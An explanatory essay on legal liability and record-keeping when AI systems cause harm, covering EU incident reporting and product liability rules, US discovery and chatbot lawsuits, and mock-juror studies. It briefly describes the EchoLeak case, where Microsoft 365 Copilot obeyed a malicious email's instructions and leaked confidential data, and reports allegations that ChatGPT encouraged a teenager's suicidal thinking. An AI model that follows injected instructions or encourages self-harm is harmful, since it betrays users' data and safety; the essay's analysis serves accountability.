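The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 days of a death. This duty will have little effect until the rules for high-risk systems start, and providers will mostly report harm to health from medical devices under the separate rules for devices. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred. If a parent received the same fever advice, ignored it and drove straight to hospital, the provider would probably have nothing to report, even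 though the fault was identical. Sidhu and colleagues contrast this with mature high-risk industries, which routinely collect reports of near misses.

Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news stories and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues point out that these rarely include the logs or system details needed to find a cause. They give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data with a malicious email. Public accounts described the attack but didn't include enough detail to establish why the AI agent followed the email's instructions.

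These databases can't show how common harm is either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 events involving AI agents. Actual harm occurred in 81 of the 336 cases in which a generative system had acted, but the researchers caution that this 24% reflects how they collected cases rather than how risky agents are.

### The EU's new product liability rules

If the family seeks compensation in the EU, the records become evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, even if the manufacturers weren't careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). An older assistant could also be covered if it is substantially modified.

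The family would still have to prove that the assistant was defective, that the baby suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive helps them in several ways:

- Once the family has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This could include the decision record, the history of the index and the 40-question test.
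- If the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
- If the case is too complex for the family to prove, they may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. For example, the vendor could use hospital notes to argue that by 04:10 the infection was already too advanced to treat.

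The explanatory introduction to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) adds that the family wouldn't have to explain how the AI system works in order to show that proof is excessively difficult. Courts should also presume a defect if a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. This presumption could become a strong incentive to keep logs, but the AI Act's logging duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest.

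The same introduction excludes information from the definition of a product, so the vendor could argue that the advice to wait was only information, like a sentence in a medical book. The family could reply that the defect was in the software that chose the wrong passage and applied it to their baby. The family's argument seems stronger, since the introduction names AI systems as products and treats their providers as manufacturers.

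The vendor couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale, because the directive removes that defence when a software update within the manufacturer's control caused the defect. It also couldn't pay the baby less on the grounds that a third party, such as a careless nurse, had contributed to the harm.

The disclosure rules have gaps, however. They cover evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a vendor who had routinely deleted a log months earlier might not face the presumption. If the family sued only the vendor, national law would determine whether they could get records from the clinic. The family has three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A clinic that keeps logs for only six months could delete the relevant one before the family sues.

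The directive also limits claims to death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, so a pupil who got the wrong mark from essay-scoring software couldn't claim for a lost opportunity alone.

Each member state must put the directive into national law. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Some countries are writing new disclosure rules, while others rely on existing ones. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make the presumptions for complex cases easier to obtain.

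### The withdrawn AI liability directive

A hospital or clinic that only uses an AI product usually isn't its manufacturer, so if the family thinks the clinic was careless to approve the new index after such a limited test, they have to rely mainly on national negligence law. The proposed AI liability directive would have helped with such a claim. Courts could have ordered deployers as well as providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and could sometimes have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output.

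The European Commission proposed that directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly regulates companies and gives an injured person no right to compensation, so it doesn't fill this gap.

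Supporters of new rules also worry about products that several companies build together. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei about this problem. In the fever case, the clinic, the vendor and the model's provider could each blame another, and the family might need records from all three to find out who was right.

### Disclosure and chatbot lawsuits in the US

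In US civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant records from the other, within reasonable limits of cost and privacy. Courts have applied this process, called discovery, to health records software. In Vargas v. Lee, for example, a New York appeals court ruled in 2019 that a patient suing a hospital could obtain the audit trail of his records.

Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data. If it fails and nobody can recover the data, a federal court can order measures to offset the harm to the other side. But the court can tell jurors to assume that the lost data was unfavourable only if it finds that the company meant to deprive the other side of it. Routine deletion under a 30-day policy, before anyone complained, would probably not lead to a penalty.

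US law also protects the confidentiality of certain analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, so that staff can discuss mistakes openly. The protection doesn't cover the original medical record, and a hospital can't hide an existing log by attaching it to a safety report.

Chat transcripts are already central to lawsuits over chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. In its response that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that the complaint quoted the chats selectively, that the full history contained more than 100 suggestions to seek help, and that Adam had broken OpenAI's terms of use.

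These are allegations and a defence, not findings by a court. The full transcript could establish what ChatGPT wrote and how often it suggested seeking help. Moderation records could show what the software detected and when, which would be evidence that the company could have intervened, but not that an employee had seen the flags. Neither could establish what would have happened if the chatbot had responded differently.

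Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that the app's design was defective. The judge distinguished defects in the app's design from the ideas it expressed, which is similar to the EU's distinction between software and information. At that stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they could support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

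### How mock jurors assign blame

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public, who acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits. A radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one case and an abnormality in the chest in the other. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions. One didn't mention AI. In the others, an AI system had either found or missed the abnormality, and some participants also learned its error rate. The university gives these results for the brain bleed:

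| What participants learned | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and a stated share of its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance, but the increase when the AI had found the bleed was much larger. A record of a correct alert can therefore be very damaging to someone who dismissed it. An alert record should be presented with the tool's error rates, because dismissing an alert is more understandable if most of the tool's alerts are false.

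The way clinicians use AI can also affect blame. In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found against a radiologist who had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result. A radiologist could prove that the first reading came before the AI's result only if the software had saved that reading before displaying the result.

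*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pattern extends to Germany, where courts rely on medical experts instead of juries. The data, from 2023 and 2024, cover 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose, then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

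All three groups judged a doctor more reasonable for accepting advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. But a doctor who rejected that advice also gave a non-standard dose, so the lower rating could partly reflect the dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. The US adults rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had recommended something else. For the non-standard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. Agreement with the AI therefore raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. Among the German physicians, it made a clear difference only for the non-standard dose.

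These experiments used short written cases without real evidence, opposing lawyers or discussion among jurors, so the percentages may not match real verdicts. Hindsight is a problem in real cases too. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that jurors struggle to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out. A red alert in a log has a similar effect, since everyone who reads it later already knows it was right.

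Fear of blame can also harm patients. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, warns, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Radiologists may therefore order follow-up tests they think are unnecessary, and patients bear the anxiety and some of the cost.

### Records that show only the final click

Suppose a NoteAssist draft leaves out a repeat blood test, a doctor approves the draft, and the patient's diagnosis comes months late. If the log contains only the doctor's name and the time of approval, the doctor looks like the sole cause. The log omits the model's mistake, a recent change to the prompt template and a manager's decision to schedule a patient every eight minutes. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest the accident takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled.

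Approval records can be mistaken for proof of a considered decision. In Zhao's example of the firm whose AI agent emails documents, the agent sent one email after a confirmation was entered in its chat window under an employee's account. But the separate server that issued permissions had no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the confirmation didn't prove that the employee had authorised the email. Zhao adds that even a complete set of records wouldn't establish what the approver understood or who was legally responsible.

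A fuller log can protect caregivers, which is a good reply to the argument that logs shift blame to them. If a parent complains that a nurse ignored a warning, the log might show that the warning never reached her screen, or that 55 of the tool's 60 alerts during her shift were false. In the NoteAssist case, the audit trail could show that a manager had extended the tool to new clinics without approval, or that the vendor knew the model sometimes omitted tests. Without these records, the doctor would find it much harder to prove that the clinic was rushed and the draft was misleading.

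A log that records only clicks tends to incriminate the caregiver, while one that also records what the system displayed, how it was configured and the workload at the time can implicate or clear anyone involved. Providers and deployers usually decide what gets logged, and they have little reason to record their own mistakes. Caregivers should therefore have a say in what the log contains, and anyone a hospital investigates should have the same access to it as the managers who bring the complaint.

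Clear rules about overrides would also help. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 professionals for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* and concluded that institutions need policies on how staff use, document, challenge and override AI output. A nurse who followed such a policy would have a better defence than one whose hospital had never told her what to do when she disagreed with the software.

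### Parents and family carers

Parents have a general duty to get medical help for a seriously ill child, but they don't have a clinician's professional duties or training. The parent in the fever case asked the clinic's assistant because they didn't know whether 38.2°C was dangerous, so it would be unfair to judge them as if they had known the guideline.

The new EU directive seems to prevent the parent's mistake from reducing what the vendor owes the baby. A court can reduce compensation because of a mistake by the injured person or by someone for whom that person is responsible, but the injured person here is the baby, who isn't responsible for the parent. The vendor might still try to recover part of the money from the parent under national law.

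A parent also has far less evidence than a hospital or a vendor. The chat on their phone shows the advice to wait, but not the passage about older infants, the rebuilt index or the 37 other families. They should save the whole conversation with its date and time, because a screenshot of only the final answer wouldn't show that they had told the assistant the baby's age. They should also ask the clinic in writing to preserve its records.
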